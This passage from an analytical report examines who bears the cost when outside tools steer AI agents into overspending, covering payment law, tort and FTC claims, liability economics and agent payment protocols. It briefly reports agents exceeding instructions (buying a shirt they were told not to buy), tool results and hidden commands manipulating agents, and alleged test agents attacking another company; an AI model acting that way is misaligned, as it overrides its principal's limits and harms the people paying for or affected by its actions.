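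A consumer whose agent bought the $400 subscription could argue that they consented only to a $40 payment. The bank could reply that the consumer had agreed to let the agent give consent, or had been grossly negligent in sharing a password. The directive doesn't mention AI agents, so a refund may depend on what the consumer and the bank had agreed about how the agent could approve payments.

European law also allows refunds of some authorised payments initiated by or through the seller. The payer must not have known the exact amount when authorising the payment, the seller must have charged more than the payer could reasonably expect, and the payer must claim within eight weeks. This could help a consumer who lets a tool charge a card for each call and then receives a surprisingly large bill. It fits the $400 subscription less well, because the agent approved an exact price at checkout.

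In the UK, a credit card issuer can be liable alongside the seller for the seller's misrepresentation or breach of contract, on items that cost more than £100 and up to £30,000. If the publisher's own tool gave false information about the subscription, the consumer might be able to claim from the card issuer. False information from an independent tool wouldn't normally be enough, because it didn't come from the publisher.

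### Stablecoins and business accounts

A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. If an agent pays with stablecoins from a wallet that the consumer controls directly, there is usually no bank or card issuer to reverse the payment. The consumer has to ask the seller for a refund or sue. A wallet run by a company might fall under Regulation E, but the law is unsettled. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in January 2025 to apply the regulation to some stablecoin accounts, then withdrew it in May.

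The invented firm has fewer rights than a consumer even if it pays from an ordinary bank account, because Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts. State laws based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code govern its transfers instead. The firm and its bank can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a password and a one-time code. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the firm is generally bound by the payment even if nobody authorised it.

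Wells Fargo includes this rule in its agreement and says the procedure is meant to verify who sent a request, "not to detect errors in the transfer". If a tool steers the firm's agent into paying $4,800 for a subscription, the agent will probably pass the check using the firm's own login. Article 4A can protect a customer that proves the order didn't come from someone it had trusted with payments or someone who gained access through a source it controlled. The firm would struggle to prove that about an agent it had connected to its own account.

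A business credit card offers somewhat more protection. Regulation Z's $50 limit on unauthorised use covers business cards, although a company with at least ten employee cards can agree to different terms. But the right to dispute goods that the buyer didn't accept doesn't apply to business credit, so the firm would have to rely on its card contract and the network's chargeback rules. If it had given its agent a card with a $500 limit, the issuer could have declined the $4,800 payment.

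## Can the loss be moved to the tool's operator, and should it be?

If the model provider, the seller and the bank can all keep their money, the principal can still try to recover its loss from the company that runs the tool. No court appears to have decided a claim over spending that a tool induced in someone else's agent. CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reported in June that cases about agents from several vendors working in a chain "have not fully arrived yet". For now, a principal has to rely on older rules about contracts, fraud, negligence, hacking and unfair trade.

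### Breach of the tool's terms

To win a contract claim, the invented firm would have to show that the operator broke a promise and that this caused a loss the contract lets the firm recover. The claim would be simple if the operator had promised to keep search results under 800 tokens, but few operators are likely to promise that. Burgess thinks users adopt tools at their own risk unless a tool has serious bugs or isn't a best effort at doing what is advertised. An honest operator whose tool finds the right pages has kept its advertised promise, even if the results are long.

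The firm could instead look for a promise in the marketplace's rules. Anthropic's directory policy asks operators, where possible, to let users exclude unnecessary text from a response. The firm could prove that a tool lacks this option more easily than it could prove that 4,000 tokens is too many. But the operator made its promise to Anthropic, not to the firm. American courts sometimes let an outsider enforce a contract if the parties meant it to benefit that outsider. The firm could argue that the rule exists to protect users, but this would be hard to prove.

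### Fraud and negligence

Fraud requires that the operator knowingly or recklessly made a false statement to get the firm to act on it. The firm must also have justifiably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. An operator that tells agents to repeat a search because the first result is "unconfirmed", knowing that the second search adds nothing, could meet these conditions. Padding alone is harder to challenge as fraud because useless text can be true.

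A negligence claim doesn't require dishonesty, but the firm would have to show that the operator owed it a duty of care, didn't take reasonable care and caused a loss that the law compensates. The type of loss is usually the problem, because American and English courts generally don't award damages for carelessness that costs someone money without injuring anybody or damaging property.

The English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) shows how strict this limit can be. Workmen damaged a cable and cut off a factory's power. The factory's owner recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on it, but not the profit on four more batches it could have melted during the power cut. The invented firm's $18,240 is like the profit on those four batches, because the longer results didn't damage anything the firm owned.

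One exception covers businesses that carelessly supply false information for others to rely on. It might help a firm whose agent bought a $4,800 subscription because a search tool gave the wrong terms of sale, but it wouldn't cover accurate results that are merely too long. The law is also unsettled where several companies' AI systems interact. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has left open how contracts that divide risk between those companies fit with negligence law.

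Even if the tool's operator owed a duty of care, it could argue that the size of the loss was unforeseeable. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial company's agent called a formatting tool to handle a corrupted record, and the tool failed. The agent then made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, costing about $50,000. If an outside company had run the formatting tool, it could have argued that nobody would expect one failed call to cost that much, and that the agent should have had a spending limit.

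*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) questions whether liability for agents should depend on foreseeability, since their behaviour is so unpredictable. But without a foreseeability requirement, the operator of a free formatting tool could owe $50,000 because of a loop in somebody else's software.

### Computer-misuse law

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to "whoever … intentionally accesses" a computer without permission (quoted in Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent*). The operator of a wordy search tool has a simple defence, because the firm's own host called the tool and asked for a response.

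The August 2026 ruling in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity makes this route harder still, because it treated the user, not the agent, as the one who "accesses" a website. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the question was new to the courts. According to JOLT Digest, the decision depended on how Perplexity's assistant worked: it ran through the browser on the user's computer, so Perplexity didn't contact Amazon's servers directly. By the same reasoning, if a tool steers the firm's agent into a forbidden website, the firm may be the one that accessed it.

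The firm would have a better claim if the tool's response contained hidden commands that made the agent run harmful programs on the firm's computers or send out its keys. The act also covers people who knowingly send commands to cause damage. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that the ruling depends on its facts and leaves open claims based on contract and negligence.

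### Unfair practices and the calls to Madagascar

The closest precedent for third-party tools steering an AI agent's spending may be a telephone billing scheme from 2000. Visitors to pornographic websites downloaded a program that disconnected their modem and called a number assigned to Madagascar. The owner of the phone line, who might be the visitor's parent, had to pay $3.99 a minute, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

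AT&T carried the calls at first and listed them on its bills as ordinary long-distance calls. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Verity International, Ltd* (2006), AT&T billed $29 million for these numbers in about seven months, up from $1.6 million in the previous year. The share it refunded after complaints rose from 8 to 38 percent, and it then stopped carrying the calls.

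The court found the companies behind the scheme liable for deception because they had led owners of phone lines to believe they must pay for calls they hadn't authorised. The FTC had to show that a representation, omission or practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was important to them, but it didn't have to prove intent. An operator that advertises short results and returns long ones could therefore be liable even if it believed its own advertising, though it probably wouldn't be if it had never mentioned length.

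The companies also argued that anyone allowed to use the computer had apparent authority to spend money through its phone line. The court disagreed because people don't normally think of a computer as a means of payment, unlike a company credit card. The invented firm gave its agent a key to a paid model account, which is much more like the credit card.

The trial court had ordered the companies to pay $17.9 million, based on what consumers lost. The appeals court rejected that figure because restitution depends on what the wrongdoer gained, and others had kept part of the money. By that measure, the search tool's operator would owe the firm at most the $1,900 it earned in a month, and nothing if the tool were free. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision the FTC relied on doesn't allow such awards, though the agency has other ways to seek money.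 Private firms can't sue under the FTC Act, but many states have similar laws that let customers sue.

A practice can also be unfair without being deceptive if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, emphasised in a 2024 dissent that the harm must be substantial and unavoidable. The search tool's operator could answer that the firm could have avoided the harm by limiting the length of results. The FTC also has little experience with such cases. Nair (2026), in *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior*, counted at least 13 enforcement actions over AI since September 2024, all about how companies had marketed their products.

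### Claims against marketplaces, developers and model providers

A marketplace that promises to check its tools could be liable if users rely on that promise and the checks are careless. Anthropic's policy describes both initial and ongoing reviews of listed software. Under its directory terms, however, Anthropic may test software and remove a tool at any time, but has no obligation to monitor the software. A firm would have a stronger case if the marketplace had kept listing a tool after many users complained about it. In the Madagascar scheme, the FTC also pursued the companies that mailed the bills, and they settled. A marketplace that handles payments and sees refund requests multiply would similarly struggle to claim ignorance.

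The developer of a host could face a product defect claim. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that courts can judge a design against existing alternatives. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes one alternative, in which the agent loads only the tool descriptions it needs and writes a program to move data between tools. In Anthropic's example, this cuts a task from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. Anthropic chose the example to promote the method, so other tasks may save less. Even so, the firm bringing the claim could use it to argue that a cheaper design was available.

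Poor records could strengthen the claim. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts treat missing or alterable logs as evidence of a design defect and require the party best able to keep the logs to disprove the claim. California's AB 316 already prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI itself caused the harm, so a host's developer couldn't defend itself there by blaming the model's decision to search again. The firm would still have to show that the developer owed it a legal duty, and the limit on recovering financial losses often applies to product claims too. A firm that built its own host has no outside developer to sue.

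The model provider has the best defence, since it supplied the tokens the firm had agreed to buy. *Agents of Chaos* describes proposals to make AI developers give up profits they earned unjustly at other people's expense. The provider, unlike the operator, received the $18,240, but a court would probably not consider that unjust unless the provider also ran the search tool or knew about the fault and did nothing.

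California's lawsuit against OpenAI may clarify what developers owe to outsiders. It alleges that OpenAI's own test agents attacked the company Hugging Face, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). A win for the state wouldn't settle what a developer owes to a customer whose own agent overspent. More such questions may end up in court, because the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether US law covers agents that go rogue.

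### Why a good claim may not be worth bringing

If the invented firm's loss were spread across 10,000 people who had each run one task, each would have lost about $1.82, and nobody would hire a lawyer to recover that. A class action could combine their claims, as it did for Google's advertisers, but the lawyers would first have to show what a normal search result looks like for thousands of different tasks. Even the firm might spend more on lawyers and experts than the $18,240 it lost.

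The operator may also be hard to find. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that society needs a way to link AI agents to the humans behind them in order to hold those humans accountable. Tools raise the same problem. Anthropic requires verified contact details from the operators in its directory, but a firm that installs a tool from a public code site may know only a username. Identifying the operator also won't help much if an intruder padded the results.

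A known operator may owe very little under its contract. Goryachev (2026), in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?*, cites an insurance industry report that found standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. For a tool that costs $1,900 a month, the cap would be $22,800, which would cover one month of the firm's loss but not two. For a free tool, the cap would be zero. An operator without assets can't pay even if the firm wins its claim.

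### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

If claims are this difficult, should the law make them easier? The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it for the least money. That party then has a reason to prevent the loss whenever doing so costs less than the harm, and society doesn't waste money on more expensive precautions.

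Suppose the search tool's operator could test the length of its results for $300 a month, the host's developer could limit and shorten results for $1,000, or the firm could pay people $6,000 to review its agent's searches. For a simple first calculation, assume that any one of these measures would prevent the whole $18,240 loss.

| Measure | Cost per month | Worth paying for if the loss would otherwise happen at least once every |
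|---|---|---|
| The operator tests its results | $300 | 61 months |
| The host limits and shortens results | $1,000 | 18 months |
| People review the agent's searches | $6,000 | 3 months |

The operator is the cheapest cost avoider. But making it liable works only if it expects to pay more in damages than it would spend on prevention. Its expected liability is the loss multiplied by the chance that someone traces the loss to the tool and recovers the money:

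- At a 10 percent chance, it is 0.10 × $18,240 = $1,824, so the operator saves money by running the $300 test.
- At a 1 percent chance, it is 0.01 × $18,240 = $182, so the operator saves money by skipping the test.

The break-even chance of being caught is about 1.6 percent. A court could make up for a lower chance by awarding more than the loss. At 1 percent, damages of just over $30,000 would justify the test. But an operator with only $5,000 in assets can't lose more than $5,000, so its expected liability would be no more than $50.

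When so few cases reach the operator, a duty on the host can work better than one on the operator. The host's developer is usually easier to identify, and the host handles every tool result. If customers could prove half of their claims against the developer, its expected liability would be $9,120, far more than the $1,000 cost of prevention. That cost is $700 more than the operator's test, but the developer would actually pay it. A duty on the marketplace could cost less than one on the host if the marketplace can run the operator's test before it accepts an update.

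The number of tools and customers can affect which party prevents the loss most cheaply. If the firm uses ten outside tools and each operator has to spend $300 a month on tests, the tests cost $3,000 a month, while one set of limits in the host costs $1,000. But if 100 firms use the same search tool and each has its own host, limits in every host would cost $100,000 a month, while the operator's single test would still cost $300. A host developer whose software is shared by many customers may also be able to spread its cost across them.

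### When several parties should take care

The best result may require care from more than one party, so looking for a single cheapest avoider can be misleading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law to warn that any party not exposed to a loss will invest too little in preventing it. The paper includes tool providers in its list of parties for AI agents, and concludes that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately decided how to divide liability among those parties.

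The invented firm's costs show why this matters. Suppose the operator's $300 keeps results at 800 tokens, and the host's $1,000 pays for cutting each result to 200 tokens after its first use. Over 10,000 tasks, the monthly costs would be:

| Who takes care | Model bill | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $24,000 | $0 | $24,000 |
| Operator only | $5,760 | $300 | $6,060 |
| Host only | $4,506 | $1,000 | $5,506 |
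| Both | $2,682 | $1,300 | $3,982 |

If only the host had to take care, the operator would have no legal reason to run its test, even though the test would lower the total by another $1,524. These figures hold only if the agent can do its work with shortened results, which wasn't true of every task in the experiments on dropping and compressing old text.

Making the operator pay for every loss would have the opposite problem, because the firm would have little reason to pay for an alarm that only helps when something goes wrong. The firm would still benefit from shorter results, which lower its normal bill.

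A negligence rule can give both sides a reason to take care. The operator pays if it skipped a reasonable test, and the court reduces the award if the firm skipped a reasonable limit. If the operator was careful, the firm bears its own loss, so it can't rely on compensation. But a court has to decide what was reasonable for each side and how to divide the part of the loss they caused together. The Shapley value is only one way to divide that part, and settling these questions is a lot of work for an $18,240 claim. A fixed standard, such as a maximum result length that the operator has to declare, would be easier to apply.

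### Who should pay?

Leaving the loss with the principal avoids these legal costs. The principal chose the tool, knows what the task is worth and can stop it. Burgess gives this position a theoretical basis with the "Downstream Principle", under which whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it. A tool can only offer a result, which the agent can accept or reject even if the result is deceptive, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent.

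This argument is more convincing for long results than for false ones. A host can count a result's tokens and shorten it before it reaches the model. But an agent usually calls a search tool because it lacks the answer, so it may be unable to recognise a plausible but false result. The principal may also depend on a host that it can't change. Burgess accepts that negligent policies for offering or accepting results could shift the blame.

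The main reasons to make the operator pay are that it can prevent the problem most cheaply and knows about an update before anyone else does. Making it pay also deters deliberate steering, which goes unpunished if the principal pays. The main objection is that the operator can't control or even see how often a host resends the tool's results. Gabison and Xian make a similar point about AI providers, which may refuse to accept risks they can't measure because they don't know how customers will use their products. They suggest that the parties divide such risks by contract once lawmakers and courts have clarified the starting position. If liability were unlimited, the operator of a free tool might shut it down or return so little text that agents have to search again.

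The case for making the host's developer or the model provider pay is that they can do something about the harm. Kolt would divide liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. Large developers are well placed to do both. Kolt also warns against basing liability only on how much control a company exercised, because a company could then escape liability by controlling its agents less.

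*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) starts from a similar principle, that responsibility should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. It applies this principle to agents that work inside a user's existing accounts, in a system where an independent body certifies the agents.

| Party in *Delegation Rights* | Main responsibilities | Likely result for the longer search results |
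|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Unsafe automation under its control, actions outside the permitted scope, missing logs | Possibly responsible, if the agent lacked basic limits |
| Platform that holds the account | Unfairly excluding certified agents, careless basic security | Not responsible |
| Account holder | Knowingly authorising malicious agents, overriding required warnings | Not responsible, unless it ignored a required warning |
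| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews | Responsible only if its review was very poor |

The table has no row for the operator of an outside tool, even though the operator can be the party best able to prevent the loss. This gap makes sense in a paper about account access, but it means the agent's provider might be liable for losses caused by a search tool it doesn't run. Zhang and Xu present the table as one possible division, not as a result of their economic model.

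The objection to provider liability is that careful customers would pay for careless ones through higher prices. Providers could also protect themselves by blocking small or unfamiliar tools. The New York attorney who wanted agent companies to cover purchases outside a user's instructions was proposing liability for a clearer kind of failure, since checking a purchase against a price limit is much easier than judging how long a search result should be.

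A marketplace could pay its users first and recover the money from the operator later. This would work especially well for small losses, because a customer with a $1.82 claim could get a refund without finding or suing anyone. The marketplace could combine thousands of such claims against one operator whose identity it has checked. The indemnity in Anthropic's directory terms, for example, would give Anthropic a basis for recovering the money.

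The marketplace might recover little, however, because the search tool's operator earns only about a tenth of what the firm loses. For a related problem, *The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents deposit money as security against the harm they cause, with larger deposits required from agents with bad records. A marketplace could demand such deposits from tool operators, but large deposits would drive out hobbyists and small companies. It might do better to limit automatic refunds to small losses with a clear cause, such as a tool that exceeds its declared length, and leave the parties to settle larger or disputed claims.

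### Flat-rate plans and insurance

A flat-rate plan moves the cost of extra tokens to the model provider without any finding of fault. If the invented firm paid a fixed monthly price for unlimited use, the longer search results would add about 6.1 billion input tokens to the provider's workload over 10,000 tasks and nothing to the firm's bill. The provider would pay for the extra computing, so it would have a strong reason to shorten old results or warn customers about the tool. It lacks that reason when it charges by the token.

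Most of that protection disappears if the plan has a usage limit. With a monthly allowance of 2 billion input tokens, the firm could complete all 10,000 tasks with short results but only 2,500 with long ones. Once the allowance ran out, the firm would either lose work instead of money or start paying by the token, as happened to the Codex user whose session switched to a pay-per-use service. Because the firm pays nothing extra before it reaches the limit, it may not notice the problem until then.

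Insurance can cover a loss even when nobody is to blame or the operator can't pay. If a loss of $18,240 has a 1 percent chance each month, the insurer needs to charge about $182 a month to cover claims, plus its own costs and profit. To give the firm a reason to stay careful, the insurer could require spending limits or make the firm pay the first part of each loss. Zhang and Xu would require the providers of high-risk agents to carry insurance or post a bond before certification.

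*The Agent Economy* describes an insurance model in which the insurer pays the victim and then seeks the money from whoever is liable. An insurer that takes over the firm's claim normally gets only the rights the firm had, so if the firm couldn't sue the operator for a purely financial loss, the insurer can't either. A popular tool also creates a risk that is hard to spread. If one update raised the bills of 1,000 insured firms by $18,240 each, the insurer would owe $18.24 million for one month, about 100 times the basic premiums it had collected from them.

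## What records and checks does an agent marketplace need?

Anyone who wants a tool's operator to repay a loss, whether a principal, an insurer or a marketplace, has to show what happened. That means answering six questions:

- What did the principal authorise?
- Who operated the tool?
- What did the operator promise?
- What did the tool return?
- What did the agent spend afterwards?
- Did the task need that spending?

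No single record is enough to answer every question about an agent's purchase. As de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan argue in *RAILS* (2026), an agent can have valid permission, pay an honest seller and receive exactly what it ordered, yet still have ordered the wrong thing.

Records can also be accurate but not linked to each other. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has an order from the person's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are correct, but nothing in them links the charge to the task.

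### What the payment protocols record

x402 attaches a payment to an ordinary web request. Coinbase released it in 2025 and named it after web status code 402, "Payment Required". If the invented firm's search tool charged its one cent per search this way, each search would take six steps:

1. The agent sends the search request.
2. The operator's server replies with code 402 and the price.
3. The firm's wallet, the program that holds its payment key, checks the amount, the recipient and the firm's spending rules, and signs a payment.
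4. The agent sends the request again with the signed payment attached.
5. A facilitator, a company that handles payments for the server, checks the payment and submits it to a blockchain, a shared public ledger.
6. The server returns the search results.

Canton describes the wallet's check as the place for spending limits, because a wallet can apply one budget across many paid tools. x402 is already heavily used, with more than 75 million transactions in 30 days, according to a figure cited in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

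For each of the firm's tasks, x402 would record 19 one-cent payments but not the $2.40 that the firm then paid for model tokens. In x402's basic form, nobody can reverse a completed payment, and a refund is a separate transaction, as Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad point out in *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026).

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) instead records permission in mandates, which are signed records of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or spend. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate proves to the seller that the agent may make a purchase, and a payment mandate proves to the payment companies that it may pay. Both contain a hash of the seller's signed order, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered the order. A payment mandate therefore fails the check if someone presents it with a different order.

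A principal who is present approves the final order, while one who is away signs an open mandate that sets limits. The agent later signs a closed mandate for a specific order within those limits. Suppose the firm signs an open mandate for one market report costing up to $500. If a false search result leads the agent to order a $4,800 subscription, the publisher and the payment companies must check the order against the limit and reject it. But if the tool steers the agent towards a poor $450 report, the order passes this check because it is within the limit.

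After a purchase, the seller and its payment processor return signed receipts. Together with the mandates, these receipts are evidence of what each party saw. AP2 does not specify how long the parties must keep this evidence, how to obtain it, or who decides a dispute.

*PCM* (2026), a paper on messages between agents, groups Mastercard's Verifiable Intent with AP2 because both use signed credentials to record who gave permission, what limits apply and when the permission ends. In Verifiable Intent, these credentials form a chain of up to three layers. One ties the chain to the user's key, one sets the limits, and one states the details of the agent's purchase. Each company sees only the parts it needs for its own check. *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents' transactions, stresses that this chain covers authorisation, not what happens to the money afterwards.

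| Question | x402 | AP2 | Verifiable Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the principal authorise? | Only the payment itself | Limits or a specific order | Limits or a specific order |
| Who operated the tool? | Only who received the payment | Only if the operator is also the seller | Only if the operator is also the seller |
| What did the operator promise? | The price | The terms of the order, if it is the seller | The terms of the order, if it is the seller |
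| What did the tool return? | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| What did the agent spend afterwards? | The tool's fee | The purchase | The purchase the agent agreed to |
| Did the task need that spending? | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |

All three protocols record payments and purchases. None of them covers the return of an independent search tool, which is where steering happens.

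### A valid signature can rest on bad information

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2. In one demonstration, a user wanted a camera for at most $50. The seller's text and tool results, together with a loosened rule in the agent's checks, led the agent to prepare a mandate that allowed $80. The user approved it, so every signature was valid. The paper recommends that fixed software outside the model compare the mandate with the user's limit, and that the approval screen show the exact maximum.

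Seven of the 48 threats concern accountability. Several involve gaps in the evidence, such as missing records of who consented to what, or a tool's prompt that looks like AP2's consent screen but leaves no trace in AP2's records. In another, the mandate lists a marketplace as the seller while a hidden sub-merchant sets the price, supplies the goods or holds the facts that matter in a dispute. The signed records then identify the marketplace but not the sub-merchant.

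The researchers scored only one of the seven as "high" risk, the failure to keep different customers' data apart on a shared payment platform. But those scores rate attacks, and a missing consent record can decide a dispute even without an attack. The researchers found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they had to build their own test system. Their list therefore covers possible failures rather than actual incidents.

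A mandate can also contain limits that the payment method doesn't enforce. With a card, the issuer can check the seller, amount and expiry date before money moves. With a stablecoin, the program that controls the coin does the automatic check, and it checks only what the wallet signed. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference the "authority gap".

In a sample of 26,653 authorised payments in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, on the Base blockchain, 98.7 percent could have been submitted by anyone who held the signed authorisation. The money could still go only to the signed recipient and only in the signed amount, so this figure isn't a count of thefts. For a dispute, the larger problem is that x402's usual method doesn't tie a payment to an order. If the firm ordered two different $400 reports from one publisher and only one payment went through, the payment wouldn't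 show which report the firm had bought.

A wallet can close that gap by including a hash of the order's terms in what it signs. Controlling who submits the payment is harder. If a facilitator submits it for an ordinary merchant account, the money has to pass through a separate program, which the wallet displays as the recipient instead of the merchant. Mandatelock, a small version of this arrangement built by You and colleagues, rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in their tests.

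Jiang and colleagues used a program that checks mathematical models of protocols to study x402, AP2 and two similar systems. They found 40 previously unreported inconsistencies, 13 of them in x402 and 10 in AP2. Typically, each step was valid on its own, but the steps together were inconsistent. In one model, a response got lost, the agent retried, and the system counted the same spending twice.

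These results apply to the models, and real software may contain extra checks. Jiang and colleagues reproduced all 13 x402 findings in Coinbase's software but only five in two other implementations, which either blocked the rest or lacked the features involved. Their 18 requirements are still useful to a marketplace. One requires a tool's inputs, its result, the payment and the receipt to refer to the same call. That would tie the search tool's one-cent fee to a particular result, but not to the model charges that followed.

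### Records about the tool

A marketplace can operate without most of these records. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Agentverse, a working agent marketplace with payments, search and star ratings. It lacks identity checks, arbitration for failed service and a way to enforce service promises. The paper rates the lack of enforceable promises as more serious than the lack of arbitration, which makes sense because an arbitrator has little to enforce if the operator promised nothing.

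**Operator identity.** A marketplace could verify each operator's identity and publish it, much as public files in advertising name authorised sellers. The operator would sign everything its tool returns with its key. If a search tool buys its results from another company, the listing should name that company too, or the marketplace will have its own hidden sub-merchants. A signature only identifies the key's owner, so an intruder who stole the key could still sign padded results in the operator's name.

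**Versioned listings.** A listing could state what the tool does, its price and the maximum length of its output. In the Agentic Settlement Protocol, a design for refundable purchases by agents, each offer's identifier is a hash of all its terms, so changing a price or deadline creates a different offer. A marketplace could identify listings in the same way and record the version with each call. Different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, so the listing needs to name a tokenizer or set the length limit in characters.

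**An agent marketplace needs a budget check before each call.** A wallet can refuse a tool's fee, but it has no information about the model tokens that the result will add. Developers could add a token budget to AP2, which allows new kinds of limit if developers define a name, a format and a rule for checking them. But AP2's mandates go to sellers and payment companies, which can't see the agent's model calls. The host or the model provider would have to enforce the limit, as with the host-side controls that stopped most test attacks.

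**The marketplace needs logs that link tool returns to charges.** Only the host can create this link. Some MCP servers used to give each session an identifier, but the July 2026 version of MCP removed these identifiers and made every request independent. The host still assembles the conversation, as Zhang and colleagues note. It would therefore have to number each task and each tool return, and log the return's number with every model call that includes that return.

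*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed standard for communication between agents, covers part of what a marketplace needs. Its usage records connect token counts to an agent's verified identity and to whoever delegated the work. If one agent hires a second, which hires a third, an auditor can trace the third agent's tokens back to the company that started the task. The records identify the agent and the model, but not the tool return that made an input longer. Once the host had supplied that information, signed token receipts like those of Du and colleagues could confirm the charges.

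### Holding the payment until delivery

In escrow, a third party or a program holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. The Commerce Payments Protocol, from Coinbase and Shopify, already does this with stablecoins, but it accounted for only 0.5 percent of the payments sampled by You et al. The Agentic Settlement Protocol adds rules for coordinating escrow with the seller's systems.

The difficulty is timing. If a seller delivers just before the hold on the money ends, the buyer could take the money back and keep the goods. Mohammadkhani and colleagues therefore use three deadlines:

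last delivery time + M < end of the hold on the money ≤ end of the seller's reservation − clock error

M is the time needed to submit and complete the payment, with an allowance for clock error. Suppose a seller reserves an item until 12:00, M is five minutes, and the clocks may differ by 30 seconds. The hold on the money must end by 11:59:30, so the seller must deliver before 11:54:30. If technical trouble at the escrow company still makes the payment too late, the company owes the seller the money.

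Someone also has to establish that the seller delivered. The protocol matches the time for objections to the strength of the proof.

| What triggers the payment | Time to object | Typical purchase |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome that anyone can check on a blockchain | None | Digital assets |
| A signed receipt that the buyer can compare with the seller's records | About 24 hours | Shipped goods, travel |
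| The seller's own signed statement | About 72 hours | On-site services, custom orders |
| The buyer's acceptance or an arbiter's ruling | Until the ruling | Freelance work |

A search result doesn't fit neatly into one category. A signed receipt could show that the result arrived and how long it was, but judging its quality is more like judging freelance work.

The company running the escrow decides when to pay the seller, subject to the required proof. If it pays too early, the buyer has to ask for a refund. Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they haven't yet measured a working system. *TessPay* (2026) describes an alternative that verifies the task before releasing any payment, and stores the user's instructions and the agent's proposed order for later disputes.

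Escrow works better for purchases than for token bills. With a token bill, the marketplace can withhold only the tool's fees, not the much larger sum paid to the model provider.

### Checking whether the service was good enough

RAILS is a proposed procedure for deciding whether an agent or service did what it was meant to do. Before work starts, the parties sign a description of the task, the conditions for accepting the result and the weakest kind of evidence they will allow. Afterwards, several checkers examine the evidence, and each must declare what it relied on. The checkers might include a program that tests fixed rules, a language model and a person. No significant payment may be based on evidence weaker than the agreed minimum, and a decision stays provisional until the appeal period ends.

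De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan don't let a language model decide alone, partly because models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers. That bias would be especially harmful in the invented firm's case, because the dispute is about results that are too long.

The evidence rule can stop a marketplace from paying an operator merely because its tool reported success, but it can't clarify a vague agreement. If the firm and the operator had agreed only on "relevant results", the checkers could follow the procedure perfectly and still disagree about whether 4,000 tokens was reasonable.

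### Deposits for larger losses

A bond, or deposit, from a tool's operator can cover losses greater than the operator's fees. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes Recourse, a system for harm that the parties can limit and measure beforehand. One example is a change to cloud settings that causes extra spending up to a cap. In Recourse, the company running the agent usually posts the bond, but a marketplace could ask a tool's operator to do the same.

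Before the agent acts, a contract sets what the action may affect, how to repair any damage, which losses count and how to calculate the payment. If something goes wrong, the system first attempts the repair and then pays for any remaining loss. A receipt signed by the cloud company, or evidence that anyone can check independently, allows automatic payment unless somebody challenges it. If only the company running the agent has signed the record, the claim goes to an arbitrator. This gives the invented firm another reason to want the operator's signature on every search result, because the operator could otherwise accuse the firm of altering its own log.

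In tests on a database, Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and local repairs alone. An ordinary escrow run by one company produced the same payouts, so the blockchain version is worth its complexity only when the parties don't trust any one company to hold the money. The prototype runs on a test network.

The size of the bond depends on how long customers have to make a claim. Suppose the marketplace promises up to $2 per task and the firm runs 10,000 tasks in a 30-day month. If the firm has 30 days to claim, the operator needs a $20,000 bond for this one customer. If it has three days, about 1,000 tasks are eligible for claims at any time, and $2,000 is enough. But the firm could easily miss a three-day deadline, because a gradual increase in cost may become obvious only on the monthly bill.

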